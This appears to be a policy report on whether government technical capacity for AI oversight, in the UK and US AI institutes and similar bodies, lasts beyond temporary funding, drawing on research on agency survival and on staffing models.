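# Whether government technical capacity for AI oversight outlasts temporary funding

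## What technical capacity for AI oversight is and how governments pay for it

Technical capacity for AI oversight is the staff, skills, tools, computing power and access that let a government test AI systems and judge what developers say about them. Since 2023 about a dozen governments have set out to build it, mostly in new public bodies. The two best known are the US institute and the UK institute. The US institute, a unit of the Commerce Department, was first called AISI, then CAISI from June 2025 and CAISSI from autumn 2026. The UK institute is formally the AI Security Institute and was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. Both test models by agreement with the companies that make them. The European Union's AI Office also enforces a law. This report calls all three oversight bodies, meaning public organisations that test, monitor or regulate AI, with or without legal powers.

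Governments have often paid for this work with temporary funding, which has an end date and no promise of renewal. Examples include grants, loans, stimulus appropriations and start-up money. Many of the specialists also hold fixed-term posts. Public administration researchers have long studied what happens to expertise when the money stops, and most of the evidence comes from fields other than AI.

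### What an evaluation team does

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written after the institute's first year, describes the work in detail. The institute's evaluators want access to a model before its release, and more access than the public gets: a version that the developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests, the ability to switch safeguards on and off, and a way to train the model further on tasks they choose. A model that refuses to discuss a pathogen may still be able to provide the information, and a determined user may find a way round the refusal. The US institute gets similar access. Its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, announced in May 2026 in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier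 AI National Security Testing* that developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards. By then, the US institute had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

Before a model arrives, evaluators trace the steps by which a capability, such as skill at coding, could lead to harm, such as a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and design tests around those steps. Some tests are sets of questions, which software marks using a scheme written by experts. Others give the model tools and a longer task, such as breaking into a practice computer and retrieving a hidden "flag". In red teaming, specialists spend hours trying to get dangerous help from the model. Uplift studies compare people who have the model with people who have only existing tools, such as internet search.

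Human-run tests are slow and expensive, so the UK institute sorted its work into tiers. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. If they find something worrying, manual testing takes another week or two, and a full expert exercise can take several weeks. There is little time to test a model before its release, so the team documented and approved its methods and drafted an outline of its report before it had access to the model.

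A score means little to an official until somebody interprets it. Evaluators compare it with a baseline, such as the performance of human experts, novices or earlier models. They also have to judge whether they got the best out of the system, because a poor result can mean that the model lacks a skill or that they prompted it badly. The UK institute conceded in its first-year account that it had "a long way to go" on this problem.

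Advising decision-makers is the last step in technical oversight work. An August 2026 job advert from the AI Security Institute, *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio*, describes a post that covers the whole sequence. The recruit would turn an ambiguous question about what a biological model might enable into an experiment, judge whether a result on a computer would hold up in a laboratory, and brief senior decision-makers. Their colleagues would include virologists, software engineers, behavioural scientists and policy specialists.

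### What people hold and what stays behind

Some of this capacity would survive a wave of resignations. Inspect, the UK institute's software for building and running tests, is open source and used by several other national institutes (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026). The code would remain, though somebody would have to maintain it. Question sets, marking schemes and baselines would remain too, but they go out of date quickly. Once every new model passes a test, it no longer distinguishes one model from another, and writing a harder test takes the same kind of expert who wrote the first. Some tools are held outside government from the start. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes a test of chemistry risks that a private company, Scale AI, published through its partnership with the US institute.

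Other parts leave with the person, including judgement about what is worth testing, skill at drawing out a model's capabilities, and working relationships with developers' own testers. Security clearance also belongs to the individual and is slow to replace. The job advertised by the UK institute needs the deepest level of British vetting, which typically requires about ten years' residence in the country.

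Potential replacements can also earn more elsewhere. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) compares base pay for technical roles, most of them senior. The ranges are $52,000 to $109,000 at the EU AI Office, $126,000 to $175,000 at the UK institute, $200,000 to $340,000 at the private evaluation organisation METR, and $241,000 to $422,000, excluding any shares, in the European offices of leading AI companies. These are advertised ranges, and they do not show how many people turned down a government job.

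Computing power and access to models depend on agreements, which can fail even when an oversight body keeps all its staff. The UK's AI Security Institute says it has priority use of public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion, but it has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British testers until US agencies had finished their own reviews, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The interruption in access was unrelated to the institute's budget and, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, lasted 17 days.

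*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) argues that independent evaluation needs freedom of judgement, the operational capability to run and repeat tests, and an institution that lasts long enough to keep assessing. It examines twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025. All twelve relied on time-limited resources, such as research grants, free computing credits from companies or a place in a joint exercise, and none documented a standing set-up with dedicated computing power, a permanent team and a multi-year mandate. Kenya's AI safety institute came closest, with the team and the mandate but no dedicated computing power on the public record. The paper concludes that project money can pay for a good single evaluation, but that the capability ends with the project "unless something outlasts" it. This is a reasoned expectation, since the study relied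 on documents and did not track whether teams dissolved after the money ran out.

A government may keep its oversight capacity and still not use it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes oversight capacity, meaning understanding plus resources such as labour and monitoring tools, from the oversight an organisation achieves, which can fall short because of cost or negligence. The paper covers oversight of AI research, chiefly inside companies, but the distinction applies just as well to a ministry that employs good evaluators and ignores their reports.

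### Where the money comes from

In the United States, an appropriation provides money, while an authorisation only permits a programme and suggests an amount. A law can therefore authorise a testing centre without funding it. The table lists the main forms of funding and the event that stops each.

| Form of funding | How it works | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Annual appropriation | The legislature votes money for one financial year | The year closes and the legislature votes less, or nothing |
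| Multi-year settlement | The government plans budgets for several years, as in a British spending review | The period runs out, or a later government changes the plan |
| Grant | A government or foundation pays for a stated project or set of posts | The grant period closes |
| Loan | The state advances start-up costs that the new body must repay | The body spends the advance, and repayment then weighs on its later income |
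| Stimulus money | The legislature votes a one-off sum in a downturn, with a deadline for using it | The deadline passes |
| User fee or levy | Regulated firms pay for their regulator | The legislature changes or caps the charge, or the industry shrinks |

Annual appropriations are hard to classify as temporary or permanent funding. They expire every year, but many agencies have relied on them for decades because legislators and staff expect the budget line to continue. A three-year grant lasts longer than a single appropriation but carries no such expectation. The UK institute has £66 million per financial year and what it calls "long-term resourcing commitments". The US institute has $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British figure, according to the Associated Press report that ABC News published as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

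### How governments hire the specialists

An employment contract may end before or after the budget that funds it. A permanent contract lasts until the employee resigns or retires, or the employer dismisses them or abolishes the job. In the US civil service, recently hired or appointed employees on probation are easier to dismiss than established staff. A term appointment ends on a fixed date unless the employer extends it. In June 2026 the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for data science and AI, advertised a two-year term appointment with a salary of £45,505 to £51,465.

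Under a secondment, an employer lends a worker to another organisation and keeps the worker's old job open or promises a comparable one. The British civil service calls this a loan when an official moves between departments. In 2024, the UK's AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, advertised a temporary post on loan or secondment for 12 to 24 months, at £85,000 to £135,000. According to another of its adverts that year, the home department, the host department and the official have to agree the terms of a loan, including the official's grade on return. When the official returns, the team loses their skills but the government keeps them, at least if the home department has a use for them. If a secondee returns to a university or a company, the government loses their skills as well.

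Contractors work for a set period or on a set task and leave when the contract ends. Their know-how leaves with them unless the contract requires them to hand over code and documentation.

A team funded until 2029 can therefore lose half its evaluators in 2027 if it hired them in 2025 on two-year contracts. Pay can also fall even if no posts are cut. The top salary in the UK institute's August 2026 job advert is £145,000, made up of £74,605 in base pay and a £70,395 technical allowance. Without the allowance, that salary would fall by almost half.

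### Four measures of survival

The parts of technical capacity can fail separately, so assessing whether it has survived means asking four questions: whether the organisation still exists, whether its budget continues, whether its skilled staff have stayed or been replaced by equally skilled people, and whether it still produces useful output.

A hypothetical country opens a Model Testing Office on a three-year start-up grant of 12 million a year. The office employs 40 people, including 30 evaluators whose contracts end with the grant. When the grant runs out, the finance ministry gives the office 5 million a year in the permanent budget. The office keeps its name, its director and its seat at international meetings, but 26 of the 30 evaluators leave. Now restricted to ordinary civil-service pay, it fills some of the gaps with policy officers. The following year it publishes as many reports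 as before, but they summarise tests that developers ran on their own models. A count of its reports would not show that independent testing had stopped.

In November 2026 the US institute still had its $10 million a year, but staff had left, it had no permanent leader and it had stopped publishing its research, ABC News reported. Expired funding does not explain these changes. The lack of publications also does not prove that testing has stopped, since a government can read results that it does not publish. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) describes a plan to transfer three senior officials out of the institute, which would lose their skills while the government kept them.

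### Why so few AI bodies have reached the end of their first money

The wave of new bodies began around the AI safety summit that Britain held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, a year after the release of ChatGPT. The UK institute dates from that month, and the US institute followed under President Joe Biden. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) reports that a second summit, in Seoul in 2024, brought voluntary commitments from companies and closer cooperation among public institutes. An international network of institutes grew out of this cooperation. It has eleven members, with average budgets of $10 million and staffs of a few dozen, according to *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026). Political priorities soon shifted, and the mandate of the UK institute, which has no basis in legislation, changed twice in 15 months, according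 to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026). The oldest of these bodies turned three in November 2026, and a British multi-year funding settlement typically covers three or four years. Bodies funded annually have had their funding renewed, but this is a weaker test of whether they can last than the planned end of a start-up fund.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Because there is so little direct experience, evidence has to come from other public organisations. Statistical studies follow large numbers of government agencies over decades and estimate the termination hazard, the chance that an agency still open at a given age will close in the next period. These studies can show which legal and political features are associated with longer survival. They don't measure what happens inside an agency, so the invented Model Testing Office would count as a survivor. Governments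 also choose those features, so a well-protected agency may last because it had powerful supporters from the beginning rather than because of those features.

Expired hiring grants provide the most direct evidence on whether capacity outlasts temporary funding, because many employers lost the same kind of grant on known dates and researchers can count posts before and after. But these grants have mostly paid for local public service workers, whom AI companies are not trying to hire. Case histories of digital-government units cover people much more like AI evaluators, and they show the order of events and the motives of those involved. However, there are few such histories, and writers tend to choose famous units.

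Personnel records show who left and when, but not how good they were. Surveys can also record why people leave, but only for those who reply, and people who say they intend to leave may stay. The budgets of fee-funded regulators can show whether income holds up when politicians turn hostile or an industry contracts. They show much less about whether a regulator spent that income on people who understood the technology.

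Evidence on the AI bodies themselves comes from official pages, job adverts and journalism. Adverts give the terms on offer but not how long anyone stayed. Press accounts of internal affairs often rely on unnamed officials, as the Associated Press report on the US institute does. International indices look more systematic but do not measure whether capacity lasts. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) checks, among other things, whether a country has a national AI safety research institution or programme and dedicated government funding for such research. A country could meet both conditions even after all its evaluators had left. Prabhakar and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their own framework, which scores what national policies provide on paper and does not estimate results.

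## Theory: why expertise built on temporary money is lost or kept

A team on temporary funding can start to lose people well before the money runs out, and it can stay weak for years after new money arrives. Most of the reasons are not specific to AI. Economists, political scientists and legal scholars identified them by studying factories, civil services and expiring laws, and the same reasons apply to AI evaluators with some adjustments.

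### How a team runs down

An evaluator whose post ends in a year has to weigh the chance of renewal against any firm offer from elsewhere, and those with the best offers have the least reason to wait. Something similar happens in private firms before they close. *Labor turnover before plant closure* (Schwerdt, 2011) used Austrian administrative records and found that workers who left up to two quarters before a plant shut differed systematically from those who stayed, and lost much less from the closure. An earlier version of the study, *Labor Turnover before Plant Closure* (2008), found that these early leavers had also earned more on average, which suggests that the plants were losing their more valuable workers first. Staff on a temporary government team have a reason to stay because their funding may be renewed, but they usually know the end date from the start, so they also have longer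 to look for other jobs.

Replacing experts who leave gets harder as the end of the funding approaches. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists slow hiring and fixed pay scales among the obstacles to bringing technical experts into government. If hiring takes six months and the grant lasts two years, even a candidate who applies on the first day can expect only 18 months of work. Someone with a permanent job elsewhere has little reason to accept that. *Civil service reform, self‐selection, and bureaucratic performance* presents a formal model in which stronger job protection draws motivated people into government careers but also makes it harder for managers to remove unmotivated ones, so more security does not always improve performance. The model gives a reason to expect short posts to deter good candidates, but it cannot show how many turn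 them down.

A short horizon also affects what people bother to learn. *Slackers and Zealots* (Gailmard and Patty, 2007) models this as a two-period game between a legislature and an official. The legislature decides how much freedom to give the official over policy. The official decides whether to invest in expertise, chooses a policy, and then decides whether to stay. An official who wants to stay keeps the job with probability p. Some officials, called zealots, care about policy, while slackers care only about material rewards. Slackers don't invest in expertise in any equilibrium. Zealots invest only if they have enough job security to benefit from what they learn and enough freedom to use it.

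Temporary funding lowers p. A lack of influence can also lower it, even in a secure job, which matters here because neither the US nor the UK institute can require a company to act on its results.

Gailmard and Patty's argument applies to expertise that is worth more inside government than outside, such as knowledge of an agency's records and procedures. Other employers already reward much of what an AI evaluator knows, so people will learn it anyway, and the danger is that they then take it elsewhere. Cameron, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2016) make a similar distinction. In their model, the personnel policies that keep motivated experts are quite different depending on whether the expertise has value in the private sector.

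Staff who leave can write down only part of what they know. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*, an article on how states acquire nuclear weapons expertise, uses a distinction from Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie. Explicit knowledge can be put into words or symbols, then stored and copied. Tacit knowledge has not been written down, and perhaps cannot be. In AI evaluation, marking schemes are explicit knowledge, but skill at drawing out a model's capabilities is largely tacit, and a newcomer learns it by working beside someone who has it. If the last experienced evaluator leaves in March and the first recruit arrives in September, the recruit gets the files but has nobody to learn that skill from.

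Tools and access can lapse too, and a developer that signed an agreement with one organisation may owe nothing to its successor. Writing a testing body into law does not necessarily solve this. A bill text that the House Science Committee (2026) published in June would require the director of the US institute to set up a process for agreements with developers, but those agreements would remain voluntary.

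### How long a staffing gap lasts

A simple stock model shows how long the damage can last:

S(t+1) = (1 − q)S(t) + h

S(t) is the number of staff in year t, q is the share who quit each year, and h is the number of hires. All inputs below are illustrative assumptions.

A hypothetical team has 50 evaluators. In the last funded year it stops hiring and 30% of them leave, so 35 remain. The new budget arrives six months late. If people keep leaving at the same yearly rate during the delay, the team shrinks to about 29 (35 × √0.7). Once funding resumes, the team hires 12 people a year and the quit rate falls to 15%. The team has 37 evaluators after one year, 43 after two and 49 after three, and gets back to 50 early in the fourth. The total shortfall is roughly 47 person-years, nearly a full year's work by the original team, although funding stopped for only six months.

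The result depends heavily on hiring. A team of 50 with a 15% annual quit rate needs 7.5 hires a year to stay the same size. The table varies only the number of hires after funding resumes. Staff numbers eventually settle at h/q, the annual hires divided by the quit rate, because at that size hires equal departures.

| Hires a year | Level at which staff numbers settle | Time to get from 29 back to 50 |
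|---|---|---|
| 7 | 47 | Never |
| 8 | 53 | About 12 years |
| 10 | 67 | About 5 years |
| 12 | 80 | Just over 3 years |
| 15 | 100 | About 2 years |

If a finance ministry only restores the team's old hiring rate of seven or eight people a year, then on these numbers the team will remain understaffed for a decade or more.

The formula tracks the team's size but not its experience. When the team is back to 50, about 17 of the original evaluators would still be there. Ordinary turnover of 15% would have left about 23 over the same period, so the interruption itself accounts for the loss of only about six. This comparison assumes that everyone is equally likely to leave. If the strongest people leave first, as the Austrian evidence suggests, the team loses more skill than the headcount indicates. Actual quit rates have to come from personnel records.

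### Why some capacity stays

Some temporary programmes survive because other organisations rely on them. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the UK institute's work informs other regulators' decisions and that the institute works with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. OpenAI's published documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities that the UK institute found, and none from the US institute. Those agencies and companies have a reason to defend the UK institute's budget, because if the institute closed, they would have to find such flaws themselves or do without its findings.

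However, supporters can keep a programme alive whether or not it works. *Temporary Legislation* (Gersen, 2007) describes a temporary American tax credit meant to encourage hiring. Congress extended it and then made it permanent, despite extensive evidence that it had little or no influence on whom employers hired. A testing body runs a particular risk if its supporters include the companies it tests, because the easiest way to keep their goodwill is to look for flaws they want found.

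Legislators and finance ministries generally start a budget from a baseline, usually last year's spending or an estimate of what existing policy will cost, and argue about changes to it. A team in the baseline keeps its money unless somebody makes the case for a cut, while a team outside it has to compete for new money. Politicians have some choice about whether to include a temporary programme in the baseline. Kysar (2011), in *Lasting Legislation*, notes that Congress has not always treated expiring laws as expiring when it estimates future costs.

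Transformer reports that the US institute's 2026 budget of about $15 million consists of a $10 million appropriation and half of a two-year, $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund. Only the appropriation gives next year's negotiators a figure to start from.

Skills can also outlive a team if a permanent organisation takes in its people. Suppose a ministry offers permanent posts to 15 of the 35 evaluators still on the team when the funding ends. If those 15 stay together and keep testing models, they can pass on their tacit knowledge to recruits. If the ministry scatters them across 15 policy desks, the government still employs them but can no longer run the tests. The ministry may also want evaluators for its own use of AI. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026), a review of how public bodies depend on AI suppliers, concludes that a public body's ability to evaluate or leave an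 AI service depends partly on the expertise it retains. A department that buys a lot of AI could therefore be a better home for evaluators than one that merely has spare posts.

### The case for an end date

A sunset clause ends a law, programme or agency on a set date unless the legislature renews it. The argument for such clauses goes back at least to Alexander Hamilton, who defended the US Constitution's two-year limit on army appropriations because it would force legislators to debate regularly whether to keep an army at all.

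Gersen extends the argument to newly recognised risks in general, and favours a presumption that laws on them should be temporary. Lawmakers know little about such a risk at first, and a vivid event may have led them and the public to overestimate it. A temporary law lets them act at once and reconsider when they know more and the alarm has faded. It also helps when companies know more than legislators do, since a company that misleads lawmakers the first time has to face them again at renewal.

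An end date also guards against entrenchment, in which an early design outlives its usefulness because removing it takes more effort than keeping it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that regulating new technology too early may lock in early designs. Sunset reviews can also strengthen legislators against the executive, according to the Mercatus Center's *Sunset Legislation in the States*, because an agency that needs their vote to survive has to take their wishes seriously.

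Few scholars want every regulatory programme to have an end date. Adler and Walker (2020) urge Congress to renew regulatory programmes more regularly, but they accept that compulsory renewal may do more harm than good in some fields. In a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, Adler opposes putting end dates on all existing powers.

Two American proposals apply the idea to AI testing. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy, require developers to take part, and end the programme after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The department would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight within 360 days and update the plan every year, so Congress would have about six years to act on the first version. The bill authorises no money. A 2026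 House draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would raise the US institute's budget to $100 million a year, but all its provisions on the institute would expire after three years. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that likes much of the draft, objects that it would build a substantial system of governance and then let most of it expire so soon.

Under the staffing formula, three years is too short for a new body to reach full size. If it hires 20 evaluators a year and loses 15% of its existing staff annually, it has 20 people after one year, 37 after two and 51 after three. If hiring instead stops in the third year and 30% of staff leave because the funding is about to end, it finishes with 26. The US institute would begin with existing staff, but the same arithmetic would apply to any new team it built with the extra money.

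### Why long-lived skills need long commitments

Kysar argues that laws without an end date should be the norm, partly because they let a government make a credible commitment. People can rely on a lasting law because Congress has to vote to repeal it, whereas a temporary law ends if Congress does nothing. Transformer applies similar reasoning to the US institute, suggesting that establishing it in statute might help it attract talent.

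Even a long record of renewals does not remove doubt about the next one. Kysar cites General Electric's 2007 annual report, which warned investors that a valuable tax provision might expire, although Congress had extended it all four previous times. Congress often renews such provisions late and backdates them. A company can still claim a backdated tax credit, but late funding for a team does not bring back an evaluator who took another job during the gap.

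Gersen's formula for valuing laws shows how much duration matters. Suppose that something brings a benefit of v each year and that people value each year's benefit at δ times the previous year's. If it lasts for ever, it is worth v/(1 − δ). With δ at 0.9, this is 10v, while three years are worth only 2.71v (v + 0.9v + 0.81v). The formula applies equally well to an official deciding whether to learn something useful only in government. If the effort of learning it is equivalent to losing 4v, it is worthwhile in a permanent post but not in a three-year one. An 80% chance of renewal every three years raises the value of learning it to about 6.5v, which is enough to justify the effort. People can therefore have reason to learn skills specific to a temporary job, provided they believe it is likely enough to be renewed.

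Making a program temporary in order to test it can also distort the test. Gersen concedes that companies may not make costly changes for a law that they expect to lapse. Legislators then see a weak response and end a law that would have worked had it been permanent. Similarly, specialists might decline to join a testing body that is about to close, and developers might not build secure ways of sharing models with it. Reviewers would then find too few staff and shallow tests, and might conclude that the idea had failed.

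Kysar's and Gersen's arguments differ less when applied to AI testing than the titles of their articles suggest. Kysar has a presumption against temporary laws but relaxes it for emergencies and genuine experiments, and a country's first AI testing body is arguably an experiment. Neither argument requires the mandate and the jobs to expire together. A legislature could review a testing body's powers and methods every three years while its evaluators held permanent civil-service posts and could move to other work if the body closed. This would keep most of the benefits of review, but the government would have to keep paying some salaries after a closure.

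### Whether fast change in AI makes staff more or less worth keeping

The value of paying to keep AI expertise depends partly on how quickly that expertise goes out of date. According to *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance* (2024), research moves so fast that expert knowledge often becomes outdated or irrelevant within months. That claim is too broad to settle the matter, because a test and the skill of writing tests may go out of date at very different speeds.

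A second formula separates them. Let T be the number of tests that are still useful, d the share that expire each year, and a the number that each evaluator writes in a year:

T(t+1) = (1 − d)T(t) + aS(t)

If 50 evaluators each write two tests a year and 10% of tests expire annually, the collection levels off at 1,000 tests, and 900 would still be useful a year after the team closed. If 80% expire annually, it levels off at 125, of which 25 would still be useful after one year and five after two. The faster tests expire, the less a government can rely on past work without current staff to replace it.

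Evaluators' skills also become outdated. If they did so as fast as the tests, a recruit fresh from an AI company would be as useful as a five-year veteran, and turnover would do little harm. Familiarity with the quirks of one family of models probably does become outdated that fast, but skill in designing experiments and an understanding of what ministers need from a result last longer. The case for long careers depends on how much of an evaluator's value comes from these longer-lasting skills, and that is an open question.

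The case for an unbroken team is stronger. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that policymakers must continually gather information about what AI systems can do and are likely to do next. A government that closes its team cannot easily catch up. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) notes that creating a new agency could take years and that any agency certifying AI models would have to keep revising its criteria. Most of the experts surveyed for *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) expect AI to outstrip governments' regulatory capacity within a decade, and spending three years or more rebuilding a team would add to the lag.

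Some turnover is also useful because AI changes quickly. A team that never lost anyone would have few vacancies for people with recent experience of building AI systems. A hiring freeze in the last funded year is therefore especially harmful, since it keeps out people with new knowledge just as experienced staff are leaving. A core of long-serving staff, joined by a steady flow of secondees, would suit the field better than an entirely permanent or entirely temporary team.

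A government could instead rely mostly on outside experts. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* argues that competing private bodies are likely to handle the technical and hiring problems better than a single government regulator. They could pay more and adopt new tools faster. The government would then need fewer specialists of its own, but it would still need some who could tell a good evaluation from a poor one.

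## Statistical studies of how long government agencies last

In *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), the political scientist Herbert Kaufman compared the agencies inside US executive departments in 1923 with those in 1973, 421 in all. Only 27 of the agencies that existed in 1923, about 15%, had closed by 1973. But the comparison missed many closures, because an agency that opened after 1923 and closed before 1973 was on neither list. Later researchers followed each agency from its opening to its closure, which let them estimate the termination hazard, or risk of closure, at each age. They found a much higher risk than Kaufman's figures suggested.

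### How many agencies close

Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, used the United States Government Manual, the federal government's official directory, to trace 426 agencies that opened between 1946 and 1997. By the end of 1997, 251 had closed. The article gives the share closed as 62% and the share still open as 38%, but 251 is 59% of 426, and Lewis does not explain the difference. *Bureaucratic Deaths*, The Wilson Quarterly's summary of the article, prints 59%. Lewis (2004), in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, reports 250 closures among 423 agencies, which is also 59%, so 59% is the safer figure. Dividing the closures by the total years of operation in the 2002 data gives an average risk of closure of about 4% a year.

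These totals depend on what counts as a closure. Lewis counted an agency as closed if the government abolished it along with all its functions, or if its name, location and functions all changed. A new name alone did not count, nor did moving a whole agency into a larger one. When the name, location and functions all change, the staff and some of the work often carry on.

Lewis's rules count both the Bureau of Mines and the National Biological Service as closures in 1995, although the government lost most of the mining specialists and kept most of the biologists. A new Republican majority in Congress abolished the Bureau of Mines, and more than 1,200 employees lost their jobs within three months, according to *The Life and Death of Public Organizations* (Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen, 2010). Most of the National Biological Service's staff and functions moved to the US Geological Survey.

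The count of terminated agencies can also be too low. Carpenter and Lewis (2004) acknowledge in *Political Learning from Rare Events* that budget cuts can leave an agency "effectively dead" while it remains legally open. They exclude such cases, partly because they consider them rare, but do not measure how rare they are.

Researchers also disagree about agencies that change a lot without closing. In 1949 the National Archives got a new name, new duties and a new parent agency, but kept its leader, building and staff. Lewis treats it as a new agency after that, while Boin and colleagues treat it as the same one and argue that Lewis's rules produce significantly more openings and closures.

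### The riskiest years

The economist Anthony Downs argued in 1967 that the older a government bureau is, the less likely it is to close, because it gains clients and allies over time. Theories of agency design instead imply that an agency is safest when it is new, because the politicians who created it are still in power, and becomes more vulnerable as they leave. Carpenter and Lewis proposed that the risk of closure rises and then falls, because politicians need time to learn how good an agency is.

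In their model, a politician creates an agency without knowing how often it will fail at its tasks or act against the politician's wishes. Both kinds of trouble are rare but costly, and the politician knows only the average for agencies in general. Leaving out a starting constant, the politician keeps track of:

S(t) = Z(t) − λt

Z(t) is the total loss the agency has caused by year t, and λ is the average yearly loss from agencies in general. The politician closes the agency the first time S(t) passes a threshold. This threshold is higher than the cost of closure because closing an agency is almost impossible to reverse and waiting for more information has some value.

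Suppose that λ is 1 and the threshold is 6. An agency has a scandal in its second year that causes a loss of 4, which brings S to 2, so it stays open. In its fourth year, a failure causes a loss of 7. This brings its total losses to 11 and S to 7, so the politician closes it. Another agency has no losses for ten years. Its S falls to −10, and only a loss of more than 16 would then close it.

The hazard therefore starts at zero, since politicians have no evidence yet. It rises as the worst agencies reach the threshold, then falls because the remaining ones are mostly reliable. In the model, agencies cannot learn to reduce their failures and politicians cannot restructure a poor agency instead of closing it, which leaves out two common ways for a struggling agency to survive.

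Carpenter and Lewis tested the idea on 398 agencies from Lewis's data, leaving out those that were temporary by design. The hazard peaked about five years after an agency began, but the exact timing is uncertain. In one of their models the peak falls at either year two or year five, in two others it falls between years five and twelve, and they conclude that twelve years is the best estimate.

The evidence for the initial rise is also uneven. In the model with the weakest assumptions about the shape of the hazard, the odds of closure are about twice as high in year five as in year one, but the difference is barely significant at the 10% level. Another model gives a much clearer result, but it allows only two shapes, a steady fall or a rise followed by a fall.

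Later work supports the general pattern. Van Witteloostuijn, Boin and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining the survival of public organizations*, studied 142 independent US federal agencies from 1933 to 2011, a period in which 74 of them closed. They estimated that the risk of closure was more than three times as high between the ages of three and nine as in the first three years. After nine years it fell back to roughly its earlier level.

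They suggest instead that the risk rises because an agency loses the protection of the president who created it when that president leaves office. When they allowed for competition between agencies, the extra risk came almost entirely after that president had left, and it made no difference whether the successor was a Democrat or a Republican. Carpenter and Lewis controlled for a change of party in the White House but not for a new president from the same party, so some of what they attribute to learning could be the loss of the founding president's protection.

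### Changes of power

In Lewis's 2002 study, an agency's hazard of being terminated was about 67% higher under a president from a different party from that of the president in office when it began. The hazard was about twice as high when one party held both the presidency and Congress, because an agency's supporters were then less likely to control either branch and block its closure. It was greatest for agencies that began under one party's full control and later faced full control by the other. These agencies were about 20% less likely to survive for ten years and 25% less likely to survive for thirty.

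Politicians sometimes close agencies that their own party created. Boin and colleagues followed 63 agencies from President Franklin Roosevelt's first term, when the government was expanding rapidly to deal with the Depression. Only 16 still existed in 2007, and more than half had lasted no longer than twelve years. A Democratic president and Congress had closed 83% of those that disappeared. Some had been set up to relieve poverty and unemployment, and were needed less as the economy recovered.

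*Credibility and Agency Termination Under Parliamentarism* (Greasley and Hanretty, 2015) examined British agencies from 1985 to 2008 and found that a change of governing party did not affect their risk of closure. O'Leary (2015) studied the public bodies that Britain's coalition government listed for abolition or merger in 2010. Political turnover was not a significant factor there either, but advisory bodies were five times as likely as other types to be listed.

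*The politics of agency death* (James, Petrovsky and colleagues, 2016), a study of British executive agencies between 1989 and 2012, concludes that politics matters more than performance to an agency's survival. This does not necessarily contradict the other two studies, because a new prime minister or departmental minister can bring new priorities without a change of party. It does imply that good work is not enough to protect an agency.

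### Deficits, budgets and end dates

Carpenter and Lewis found that agencies are more likely to be closed when the government has more money, even though politicians often justify closures as a way to save it. In one of their models, an extra $100 billion of federal budget surplus, in 1995 dollars, raises the termination hazard by about half. They attribute this to the initial cost of closing an agency. The government may have to pay severance, relocate staff, move programmes elsewhere and spend more on other things to win over the agency's supporters.

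Carpenter and Lewis acknowledge that mergers could also explain the link between surpluses and closures. When the government created the Drug Enforcement Administration, it closed four smaller drug agencies, so the data would show four closures at a time when the government was expanding its work. If such mergers happen mainly in years when money is plentiful, surpluses will appear to cause closures. Carpenter and Lewis checked this by controlling for the number of new agencies each year. The effect of surpluses became smaller, lost statistical significance in one model and was borderline in the other two.

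In Britain, by contrast, Greasley and Hanretty found that heavily indebted governments were more likely to close agencies, and that this effect was stronger under left-wing governments. Accumulated debt differs from a one-year deficit, but the two results together give no firm basis for predicting what a finance ministry under fiscal pressure will do.

None of these studies directly measures temporary funding. The closest category in Lewis's 2002 data covers agencies that were temporary by design or had a task tied to a particular period, such as a war. Their hazard of closure was almost four times that of other agencies. Comparing the results with and without these agencies shows that there were only 20, and that 18 had closed by the end of 1997. Some may have closed because they had finished their work, which would be a sign of success.

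van Witteloostuijn and colleagues come closer. They recorded whether an agency began with a sunset clause, which they defined broadly enough to include a fixed budget for its whole life as well as a closing date or a specific goal. Agencies with such a clause had about three times the hazard of those without one. But Boin and colleagues found no significant effect among the New Deal agencies, only 11 of which had a sunset clause. Those 11 lasted an average of almost 22 years, so some clearly found a way past their planned end.

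The size and source of an agency's budget may also affect how long it lasts. In the study of independent agencies, those in the bottom quarter by budget had more than three times the hazard of ending that the others had. Having their own revenue made no significant difference. In Lewis's work, a separate line in the federal budget did not reliably protect an agency after controlling for its other features.

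Competition for money may also shorten agencies' lives. Van Witteloostuijn and colleagues found that an agency's hazard of termination fell as the number of independent agencies grew to 66, then rose. Above 66, a 10% increase in the number of agencies raised each one's hazard by about 19%. They interpret this as a limit on how many agencies the federal government can sustain, although federal revenue had no significant effect in their models.

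### What a statute adds

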